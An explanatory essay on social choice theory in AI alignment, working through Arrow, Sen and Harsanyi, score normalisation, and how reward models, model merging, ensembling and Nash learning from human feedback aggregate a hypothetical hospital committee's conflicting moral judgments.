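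Mishra also relies on Sen's theorem about private choices. Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each person decides whether to read the book, Lewd will read it and Prude won't. Yet both would prefer that Prude read it instead. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give two people the final say over their private affairs.

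Mishra infers that RLHF cannot respect everybody's private preferences, and that a model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The second claim goes too far, because both theorems show only that a rule must fail on some profiles. Many users could still get what they want on the profile that actually occurs. Mishra's version of Sen's case, about whether a chatbot should call a political party fascist, doesn't produce a contradiction, because the two people's protected choices fit into one consistent ranking.

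Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for narrower groups. Publishing the rules would let people object to them. Narrower groups may disagree less, but the theorem still applies to them, even to a three-member committee deciding one question.

The theorem is also harder to apply to whole AI models than to a short list of policies. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), this is because the alternatives are enormous sets of model parameters rather than separate options that people can rank.

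Developers see only some people's judgments on some questions, so they might hope that more data would help. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies this situation. A system receives a random sample of rankings, each showing how one person ranks the possible outcomes on one issue, and must produce a ranking for every issue. When each issue has only two outcomes, majority voting with enough samples comes close to the best result the system could give the whole population. Halving the acceptable error requires roughly four times as many samples.

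With three or more outcomes, Arrow's problem returns. Qiu proved that no such system can meet three conditions at once: respect unanimity, respect independence, and settle on an order for any two outcomes whenever the population is not evenly split between them. This holds even if unanimity and independence are relaxed to allow for sampling error. In the proof, the population is divided into an odd number of equal blocks, and everyone in a block agrees. As the sample grows, the system's answers stabilize, and each block acts like a single voter in Arrow's theorem. The conditions therefore still conflict even when there is enough data to remove the sampling error.

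This result assumes that the system can give any combination of answers. Qiu also considers systems that can't, such as a jury that refuses to punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. The impossibility remains if there is even one issue on which the system can rank three outcomes in any order without changing its other answers. If there is no such issue, a system can sometimes meet all the conditions by limiting its own answers, rather than by limiting how the members can disagree, as Black's solution does.

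Conitzer and colleagues accept Arrow's theorem but draw a more practical lesson from it. Since 1951, researchers have worked out the effects of weakening each of its conditions. For rankings, they usually conclude that a group must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. That leaves many rules with well-understood strengths and weaknesses, and developers have to choose one and justify it. An and Du (2026) add in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that worst-case results can rule out methods that perform well on realistic data, but they warn that such methods may fail badly when the data change.

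The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three reasonable voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head results, which form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It drops the narrowest majority, the one for A over B, so B wins.

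A developer who used any of these rules could truthfully say that the group had voted. To defend the result, they would also have to explain why that rule suits the decision. Instant runoff might suit a group that cares most about first choices, while the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable.

The members may disagree about this too, and a vote on the rule would need a rule of its own. Mishra sees the same difficulty in getting AI companies to agree on a common rule. Ana, Ben and Cho should find it easier to agree before any cases arrive, when they don't yet know whom each rule will favour.

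## Can the strength of members' convictions be added up?

The committee's majority cycle comes from using rankings alone. Suppose the individual models also report how strongly each member feels, on a scale from 0 for the member's worst policy to 10 for the best:

| | Ana | Ben | Cho | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| Sickest first | 0 | 8.5 | 10 | 18.5 |
| Lottery | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

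The totals can't form a cycle, and "youngest first" wins narrowly. But adding the scores makes sense only if one of Ana's points represents the same strength of conviction as one of Ben's.

Sen (1999), in the Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explained that such comparisons make it possible to meet all of Arrow's conditions, even if they show only who is better off than whom. A rule could then compare the least satisfied member under each policy and choose the policy where that member is best off. On the committee's scales, this gives a three-way tie, because each policy gets a zero from at least one member. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, warns that even with much fuller comparisons, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

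Comparisons can also be rough. Sen thinks we can be confident, without an exact scale for anyone, that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. The committee might agree only that each member's points are worth within 10% of a standard amount. Youngest first and sickest first would then both beat the lottery whatever the exact values, but which of the two ranked higher would depend on those values.

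### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding scores rather than combining them in some other way. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains his argument with very little mathematics.

The argument uses risk to give the scores a meaning. Ana's 9 for youngest first means that she considers it exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of her favourite policy and a 10% chance of her least favourite. Anyone who is coherent about risk can be given scores like this, and the value of a gamble to them is then its average score, weighted by probability. Coherence here has four requirements:

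- The person can compare any two prospects.
- Their comparisons form a consistent order.
- If they think one prospect better than another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both doesn't change that. This is called independence, though it is a different condition from Arrow's.
- If they rank A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse. This is called continuity.

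Suppose every member is coherent in this sense, and so is the group. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity about gambles: if every member thinks one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also thinks it better, the group ranks it higher. Harsanyi's theorem is that the group's value for any option *x* must then be a weighted sum of the members' scores:

V(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

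Here *u*ᵢ(*x*) is member *i*'s score for *x*, and *w*ᵢ is a positive weight.

The reason is easiest to see if Ana and Ben can each receive a separate gift. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both receive their gifts or neither does. In another, the toss decides which one of them receives a gift. Each has a 50% chance either way, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the group must be too. To the group, the value of both gifts plus the value of no gifts therefore equals the value of Ana's gift alone plus the value of Ben's alone. If no gifts counts as zero, the value of both gifts is the sum of their separate values. When only Ana is affected, the group's scale must be hers multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

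The committee can't choose a separate hospital policy for each person, such as a lottery for Ana and treating the youngest first for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem can be proved without assuming such separate choices are possible, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same group judgments.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and on this committee they determine which option wins. With equal weights, youngest first wins. If Cho's weight rises by 6%, sickest first wins by 19.1 to 19. If Ben's weight is halved instead, the lottery wins with 15 points, against 14.25 for sickest first and 14 for youngest first. All three results satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

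Agreeing to count everyone equally doesn't solve the problem either, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary and equal weights mean nothing until the committee has decided how the scales compare. Sen points out that if members disagree about the comparison, combining their opinions looks like a social choice problem of its own.

### Equal ranges or equal variances

The table gives every member a scale of the same length. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this method, called range normalisation, for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. He thought it fair to treat each theory's best available action as equally right, and each theory's worst as equally wrong. Economists call the method the zero-one rule, and Daniel Hausman argued that it is the only way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

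Sen had already objected in 1970 that other scales look equally fair. For example, each member's worst option could score 0 and that member's scores could add up to 1. On that scale, the committee's top option is "sickest first", with 1.13 points to 1.01 for "youngest first".

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for giving every scale the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing each member's scores by their standard deviation gives:

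| | Ana | Ben | Cho | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | 0 | 1.93 | 2.45 | 4.38 |
| Youngest first | 2.00 | 2.27 | 0 | 4.27 |
| Lottery | 2.22 | 0 | 1.22 | 3.45 |

(The totals use unrounded scores.) Now sickest first wins. Ana's and Ben's scores have a higher variance than Cho's because Ana and Ben each put two policies near the top and one at the bottom, while Cho's scores are evenly spaced. As a result, Cho's scale ends up longer than theirs.

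Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend this as the best way to give everyone an "equal say", and offer two arguments. In the first, a member's scores are the coordinates of a point, so Ana is at (10, 9, 0). Someone who gave every policy the same score would have no influence, so the distance from a member's point to the nearest point with equal coordinates can measure how much say that member has. On the original scales, Ana's distance is 7.8, Ben's 7.6 and Cho's 7.1. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations of the members' scores, so equalising the variances also equalises the distances.

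The other argument is that equal variance is the only method that gives every member the same expected benefit from a tiny increase in their own weight. This holds if nobody knows in advance what the other members' scores will be, and if the benefit is measured on the scales that the method itself produces.

Both arguments depend on choices that someone could make differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure. Measuring distance by the largest single difference leads back to range normalisation. Adding up the absolute differences leads to another method, which agrees with range normalisation when there are only three options. Equalising each member's chance of deciding the outcome, regardless of how much the outcome matters to them, also agrees with range normalisation in that case. So youngest first wins under all of these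 alternatives. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another member of the project, is less confident than the paper and describes the search for a principled method as having failed "in a certain sense".

Small errors can also change the result. Under range normalisation, youngest first leads by half a point, so the result becomes a tie if Ben's model scores sickest first at 9 instead of 8.5. The choice between these methods would be the main worry only if the individual models were very accurate about strength of feeling.

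### Which options belong on the scale?

A scale's length depends on the options it covers. Suppose someone adds a policy of auctioning the drug. Ben considers it as bad as the lottery, and Cho considers it as bad as treating the youngest first. But Ana thinks it is as far below sickest first as sickest first is below the lottery. With the auction at zero, her scores become 10 for the lottery, 9.5 for youngest first and 5 for sickest first. Sickest first now wins by 23.5 to 19.5, although nobody wants an auction and nobody has changed their mind about the other policies. Comparable scores can satisfy Arrow's independence condition, but making scores comparable by normalising them over a list of options does not guarantee that they will.

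Resetting the scales for every decision makes things worse, because the committee's majority cycle returns when members choose between only two options. Each member's better option then scores 10 and the worse one 0, so adding the scores is the same as taking a majority vote. Giving each member's scores equal variance has the same effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this kind leads to cycles if applied one decision at a time.

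They therefore prefer to set each scale once, across all the decisions that might arise. This also gives a member's view more weight in the cases they care more about, which one vote per case cannot do. But it is hard to do in practice, because somebody has to decide which cases might arise and how likely each is, and the individual models have to give believable scores for all of them.

The Borda count doesn't ask for scores, but Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, raises the objection that it seems to turn rankings into strengths anyway. It treats every step in a ranking as equally large. Ben thinks his step from youngest first to sickest first is small, but it counts for as much as his step from sickest first to the lottery.

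### Is a moral conviction a quantity?

Harsanyi's theorem is usually applied to welfare, where each person's scores measure how good an outcome is for them. Respecting unanimity is then very plausible, because nobody has reason to complain about a policy that is better for everyone. Ana's scores instead record what she thinks is right for patients who are not on the committee, and a policy that all three members prefer could still be worse for every patient. The mathematics is the same, but respecting unanimity needs a different defence, such as that the system is supposed to represent these three people. The weighted sum would then represent the committee's opinions, which may be wrong.

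The scores also may not measure conviction. Sen objected to Harsanyi that scores derived from gambles may not measure well-being, because they also reflect attitudes to risk. The same objection applies to scores for ethical views. Ana's 9 could mean that she thinks treating the youngest first is almost as good as a lottery, or that she thinks it is much worse but is unwilling to risk ending up with her worst policy. Two members with the same convictions but different attitudes to risk would get different scores.

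Some moral views also violate the coherence requirements. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to judgments about society, and Ana could make a similar argument. Suppose two patients are equally young and sick, and she thinks it would be equally good to give either of them the drug. Independence then implies that tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug is no better than giving it to the first patient. Ana disagrees, because only the toss gives both patients a chance. She can make her judgments coherent by treating "received the drug after a fair draw" as a different outcome from "received the drug". But then her model has to represent how the decision was made as well as who got the drug.

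Absolute prohibitions conflict with continuity. If a member would not accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of deceiving a patient, whatever the benefit, no finite score for deception can represent that view. A nearly absolute prohibition can be given a finite score, but it would be enormous. Without normalisation, one member with such a view could outweigh any number of colleagues. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such views fanatical, and avoiding the influence of fanatical views is one of the main reasons for giving everyone an equal say.

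Range normalisation doesn't fully achieve this if the scale covers every possible decision. Suppose 99 members of a committee of 100 think it would be slightly better to tell a frightened patient a comforting lie. Their scales also have to cover atrocities, so the lie makes a difference of only 0.05 points to each of them, or 4.95 points in total. The other member scores every permitted option 10 and every forbidden option 0. That member considers the lie forbidden, so it scores 10 points lower than not lying, which outweighs the combined preference of the other 99.

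Giving members' scores equal variance can help, because it shortens scales on which options cluster at the two ends. If the 99 members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the absolutist forbids half of all options, the 99 win by 9.9 to 2. But if the absolutist forbids only one option in a hundred, the standard deviation of the absolutist's scores falls from 5 to about 1, and the 99 lose again, by about 10.05 to 9.9. An absolute objection would therefore carry more weight when the thing it forbids is rare.

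An absolutist might complain that any normalisation misrepresents their view by making it no stronger than everybody else's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a related objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This is a problem for their main subject, how one person should decide between moral theories, but it supports their approach on a committee, because the members are people. Equal variance could be a fair way to share influence even if it doesn't reflect how strongly anyone feels.

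### Agreeing for opposite reasons

So far, the members have disagreed only about values. Members of real committees also disagree about facts, such as how well the drug works in older patients, which makes respecting unanimity much harder to defend.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each scores winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each believes he has an 85% chance of winning, so the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him. Both prefer to fight, but only because they disagree about who will win. If each gave himself a 50% chance, the duel would be worth −2 to both.

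Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a group has no reason to respect agreement based on conflicting reasons, which the paper calls spurious unanimity. Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end a traditional way of life that they dislike. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outsider no case for building the bridge, because their reasons conflict.

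The conflict can also be purely about values. In another version, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and tolerates the second, while the other wants the second and tolerates the first. Mongin rejects this agreement too, which seems too strict for a committee. People often accept a compromise for different moral reasons without either side being wrong about what will happen. When they agree because of opposite predictions, at least one side has misjudged the likely effects.

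Differences in belief also undermine Harsanyi's theorem. When members differ in both their probabilities and their values, a group generally can't be coherent and respect every unanimous preference unless it takes its probabilities or its values from a single member. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this by requiring the group to respect unanimity only about choices where all the members agree on the probabilities. They prove that the group's values must then be a weighted sum of the members' values, and its probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities. This solution assumes that people have exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that a similar conflict can return when people have only a range of probabilities, even if everyone has the same range.

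Averaging probabilities can also go badly wrong when members know different things. Mongin describes an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without telling each other the colour. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and someone asks how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Anyone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the other person would have to have drawn one too. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

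If the two people told each other what they knew, they would see this at once. Individual models that vote separately don't exchange information, so a combined model that averages their beliefs can miss what the members know between them.

### Should better forecasters gain influence?

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) take the opposite approach to Mongin and accept each person's own estimate of what a policy is worth. They ask what an AI system must do to serve several people efficiently, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, by their own estimates.

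In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. The robot could split the cake whatever its colour, which would give each of them a score of 20. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects to win this bet, so each calculates an expected score of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet to the split, although neither cares about the colour.

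No robot that gives Alice's and Bob's scores fixed weights can carry out this policy. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient system has to evaluate each action using each person's own beliefs, and change the weights as evidence comes in. After observations *o*, person *j*'s weight is proportional to

*w*ⱼ × Pⱼ(*o*)

where *w*ⱼ is the person's starting weight and Pⱼ(*o*) is the probability that the person's original beliefs gave to those observations. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never change relative to one another, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

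On the drug committee, this would make the weight of a member's values depend on how well that member forecasts. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ben thinks each young patient has an 80% chance of recovering with the drug, and Ana thinks the chance is 50%. If the first five young patients all recover, Ben's weight becomes about ten times Ana's, because 0.8⁵ is about ten times 0.5⁵. Ben's values would then dominate decisions about who gets the drug, even though Ana's view that every patient has an equal claim is not a forecast and the recoveries are no evidence against it.

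Mongin's criticism also applies to the bet itself, since Alice and Bob both like it only because they disagree about the colour. Whatever the colour is, the bet gives one of them 30 points and the other none, while splitting the cake would have given them a total of 40.

Still, Critch and Russell have a practical reason for allowing such bets. Critch mainly wanted to make sharing a powerful AI system attractive to parties, such as rival states, that might otherwise race to build their own. Two states may reasonably gamble with their own interests, but a hospital committee would be gambling with its patients' treatment, so it has less excuse for letting members gain moral influence by forecasting well.

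The alternative is to combine the members' values and settle the facts separately, from the best available evidence. The pairwise comparisons used to train most individual models don't allow this, because each choice reflects both values and factual beliefs. Among the kidney interviewees, better medical evidence could change the answers of those who worried that heavy drinking would damage the new organ, but not of those who held patients responsible for their drinking. A committee could reduce the problem by giving every member the same estimates of each patient's chances before asking who should get the drug.

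## What happens when language models are merged or trained on pooled judgments?

So far, each individual model has produced a ranking or a set of scores, and a separate rule has combined them. If the individual models are language models, developers can also combine them in other places:

- They can average the models' weights, the numbers that fine-tuning adjusts, to make a single model.
- They can run all the models side by side and average the probabilities for each next word.
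- They can give each member a reward model and train one language model on a combination of the rewards.
- They can train one reward model on everybody's comparisons.
- They can let each model write an answer and use another program to fuse the answers.

Each of these involves an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose one.

### Averaging the weights

Merging usually starts with one base model and several fine-tuned copies of it. If θ₀ is the base model's list of weights and θₖ is the list for copy *k*, then Vₖ = θₖ − θ₀ records what fine-tuning changed. The merged model is

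θ = θ₀ + γ₁V₁ + γ₂V₂ + … + γₙVₙ

where the γs add up to 1 and set the importance of each copy. The merged model costs no more to run than one copy.

*Pareto Merging* (Chen and Kwok, 2024) describes an early use of this formula called rewarded soups. Developers tune one model to each objective, and a user's priorities then determine the γs. Personalized soups (Jang and colleagues, 2023) likewise splits preferences into several dimensions and merges the models afterwards. Both methods blend qualities of an answer to suit one user. On the drug committee, the merged models would instead be Ana's, Ben's and Cho's, and the γs would be their voting weights.

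If a model scores options with a weighted sum of features, as the car system does, averaging the weights of several models gives exactly the average of their scores. But language models multiply weights together across layers, so a merged model's output can differ from the average of the original models' outputs. For example, a tiny network that outputs *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x* gives *x* with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Two people with these models would agree about every case, but averaging the weights gives (0, 0), so the merged model always outputs zero.

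Defenders of merging can reply that copies of one base model rarely end up so far apart. Suppose the base model is (1, 1), and fine-tuning moves Ana's copy to (1.1, 1) and Ben's to (1, 1.2). Their outputs are 1.1*x* and 1.2*x*, which average 1.15*x*. The merged model, (1.05, 1.1), outputs 1.155*x*. The error in the coefficient of *x* is a quarter of the product of the gaps between the copies' two parameters, 0.1 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.005, so it shrinks quickly as the copies get closer.

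Some evidence supports this reply. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merged several value models, which steer a language model towards answers that will score well. The merged model gave nearly the same results as running all of them and combining their predictions. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) cites earlier studies in which merged models were more accurate and more stable than individual ones. But *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) claims only that separately tuned models can "sometimes" be combined, and Chen and Kwok warn that plain averaging often performs poorly because the changes made to different copies of a model conflict.

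Newer merging methods drop some of the weight changes and settle cases where one copy raised a weight and another lowered it. This makes sense when the copies have learned different skills. On the committee, though, the conflict may be the moral disagreement itself. These methods would settle it one weight at a time, and because no single weight stands for a moral claim, nobody could explain the outcome to Ana.

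Even a flawless merger would only average the members' scores, which can hide a minority's views, as in the car system. Merging can also give extra influence to a member whose fine-tuning happened to move the weights further. Chen and Kwok's method learns a range of mergers, so each user can pick a preferred mix. This works well when each person can have their own model, but the hospital needs one decision.

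### Averaging word by word

Running the models side by side avoids the problem with weights. A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next one. The usual method averages these probabilities across the models at each step. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) distinguishes this step-by-step averaging from averaging over whole answers.

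Suppose Ana's model always answers "Hold a lottery" and Ben's always answers "Treat the youngest first". Word-by-word averaging gives each opening word a 50% chance. If the answer opens with "Hold", Ben's model has to continue a sentence it would never have started, and might add "the drug for the youngest". Up to a quarter of the answers could then be "Hold the drug for the youngest", which neither model would have written alone. Averaging over whole answers would give Ana's answer half the time and Ben's the other half.

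Developers can also multiply the probabilities instead of averaging them. Suppose the two models are less certain:

| | Ana's model | Ben's model | Average | Product, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 80% | 2% | 41% | 13% |
| Youngest first | 15% | 60% | 37.5% | 72% |
| Sickest first | 5% | 38% | 21.5% | 15% |

Multiplying the models' probabilities gives each member something close to a veto, because a single probability near zero keeps the product near zero. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* found that products and similar methods were consistently more accurate than word-by-word averaging. But accuracy can be measured only when there is a right answer, so this is weak evidence about how to handle differences in members' values.

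### The vote inside a reward model

The reward model in ordinary RLHF ranks answers as a Borda count would, at least in an idealised case. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let P(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer answer *y* to answer *z*, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward for *y*. The reward model predicts that share as

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney study, with *r* as the logarithm of the score *p*. Training looks for the rewards that minimise

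L(*r*) = −Σ P(*y*, *z*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of answers. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one reward makes no difference to L. Setting the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) to zero gives

Σ σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = Σ P(*y*, *z*)

where both sums now run over all of *y*'s rivals *z*. The right-hand side is the average number of rivals that people rank below *y*, which is *y*'s average Borda score. The left-hand side is the number that the reward model predicts. If each answer also counts as half a win against itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of the reward for every answer. So an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

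Take the group in which 55 members share Ana's ranking (lottery, youngest, sickest) and 45 share Ben's (youngest, sickest, lottery). The best-fitting rewards are 1.52 for youngest first, 0.99 for the lottery and 0 for sickest first. They imply these shares:

| | Real share | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer youngest to lottery | 45% | 63% |
| Prefer youngest to sickest | 100% | 82% |
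| Prefer lottery to sickest | 55% | 73% |

The totals for each policy are right. For example, "youngest first" has 45 + 100 = 145 in the first column and 63 + 82 = 145 in the second. But every individual comparison is wrong, and the first has the wrong winner.

Later training can magnify the mistake. In the idealised case, RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*s* × reward), where *s* is the strength of the training. If the language model was initially equally likely to recommend youngest first and the lottery, it would become 1.7 times as likely to recommend youngest first as the lottery at *s* = 1, and about 200 times as likely at *s* = 10.

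Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace each split between annotators with the majority's answer. The lottery would then win both its comparisons, and the reward model would rank it first. This step turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, so it can change who gets the drug.

The majority cycle among Ana, Ben and Cho causes a different problem. Two thirds of the committee favour each policy over the next one in the loop. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same numbers to show that no set of rewards can fit these shares. Predicting a two-thirds share requires a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69. The three gaps would have to add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a loop of any three numbers add up to zero. The best fit gives all three policies the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

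A more detailed reward model doesn't help with this, because it can distinguish answers that a crude one may treat as identical, and so has more cycles to fit. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they learn weights for features that many answers share. This can violate even unanimity, with the model ranking one answer above another that every voter prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) illustrates this with a single voter.

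Suppose a reward model is trained on comparisons from a single voter, who values an answer at 0.1 times its first feature plus its second feature. Answer A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.05, 0.05). Their values are 0.1, 0 and 0.045, so the voter ranks them A, C, B. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature. If the total size of the reward model's weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all of the weight on the first feature. The reward model then ranks C below B, although the voter prefers C.

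With several voters, disagreement can create a similar limit, because large weights are penalised on every disputed comparison. Earlier work had found such failures in reward models that use weighted sums. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that they can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some simple neural networks. For weighted sums, they show that unanimity holds in an idealised case where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. A developer's choice of which comparisons to collect therefore also affects the result.

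### Near-duplicates and bland answers

Since a reward model ranks answers much as a Borda count does, duplicate answers can change which one it ranks first. In the group of 100, youngest first beats the lottery by 145 points to 110. Suppose the language model generates nine wordings of "treat the youngest first", and no member prefers one wording to another. Counting ties as half a point, each wording gets 545 points and the lottery gets 550. The lottery now wins because each added wording gives it 55 points, one from every member who prefers it to youngest first, but gives each of the other wordings only 50.

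To fix this, Halpern and colleagues treat possible answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. They weight each answer in the training data by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data, so answers in a crowded region each get little weight. Training then multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two answers. If people's preferences change gradually across the space, adding a near-copy of an answer barely changes the rewards.

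The repair depends on the similarity measure. "Give her the drug" and "Don't give her the drug" share most of their words, so a poor measure might treat them as versions of the same answer.

The Borda count also favours answers that are widely acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Suppose a chatbot can offer the committee a fourth answer, which lists the considerations on each side and recommends nothing. If Ana, Ben and Cho each rank it second, it wins with 6 points to each policy's 4, although it is nobody's favourite. Majority voting would choose it too, since it beats each policy by two votes to one. That may be the best reply to a member of the public asking about medical ethics, but it doesn't tell the surgeon whom to treat.

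### How much can the group lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value a group could lose when a model learns only from comparisons. They assume that each person's value for each answer lies between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value the group could have had to the average value the method delivers. With a distortion of 5, a group might get only a fifth of the value that was possible.

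They also assume that a person chooses answer *y* over answer *z* with probability σ(β(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))), where *u* is the value the person assigns to an answer and β measures how closely choices follow those values. When β is 5, a person picks the answer they value more 62% of the time if the two values differ by 0.1, and over 99% of the time if they differ by 1.

Suppose 60 people value X at 0.1 and Y at 0, and another 40 value Y at 1 and X at 0. On average, Y is worth 0.40 and X only 0.06. When β is 5, the 60 people choose X so unreliably that Y wins 62% of all comparisons. When β is 20, they choose X 88% of the time, and X wins with 53%, which gives the group less than a sixth of the value it would get from Y. The result is worse at the higher β because the 60 people choose more consistently, so their choices no longer show how little they care.

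The table gives approximate worst cases for large β. The last column adds a limit on how far the language model can drift from its starting point during training.

| | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Ordinary RLHF | β | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |

Gölz and colleagues had placed the distortion of ordinary RLHF without the limit between β and a multiple of β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of that gap by proving that the Borda count's distortion is at most β(1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ), which is 5.07 when β is 5. The same bound holds for Copeland's rule. Choosing the favourite of one randomly selected person does worse, because its distortion grows with the number of options.

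The limit on drift hurts ordinary RLHF because it makes the sizes of the reward gaps matter as well as their order. If developers also choose the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper bound, even for a fixed β.

These are worst cases, and most groups will lose less. The calculation also requires everyone's values to be on the same scale, which is doubtful for moral convictions. If strength of feeling matters, better questions might help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the distribution of voter types. They also report that the time people take to answer can help show how strongly they feel.

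### Letting answers compete

In 2024, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, instead of giving each answer a single score. The language model then plays against versions of itself. Each side writes an answer, and the answer that people would be more likely to prefer wins. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative can beat more than half the time.

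With a fixed list of answers and no limit on drift, this is equivalent to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the rule always chooses it, so the group of 100 gets the lottery. In a majority cycle, the rule chooses at random, so Ana, Ben and Cho would get each policy a third of the time.

When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the outputs have different chances of being picked. In Mishra's example, output 1 beats output 2 by 10 percentage points, output 2 beats output 3 by 50, and output 3 beats output 1 by 40. Each output's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the rule picks output 1 50% of the time, output 2 40% of the time and output 3 10% of the time. No other way of choosing among them would win a majority against this mixture on average.

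Exact copies of an answer don't affect the rule, but near-copies can. Nash learning also can't measure how strongly members feel when their choices are very consistent. In the example with β at 20, it would always choose X, as ordinary RLHF would. It guarantees only that no method using the same anonymous comparisons has a much better worst case. When it does randomise, it has the same drawback as drawing a member's name.

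### Fusing moral agents

The remaining approach lets each model answer separately, then combines the answers. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) tuned one copy of a language model to each of five moral values: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Another model then used the five answers and a profile of how much a user cared about each value to write a single reply.

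Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, built a successor called VAS-CFA with the same five values. They worried that blending whole answers would mix incompatible commitments, so a language model first splits each answer into short moral claims, such as "ensuring your child grows up healthy is important". A classifier scores every claim on each of the five values. The system then combines the scores, or the rankings they produce, for all 26 sets of two or more values. It selects one claim, which a final model rewrites as an answer.

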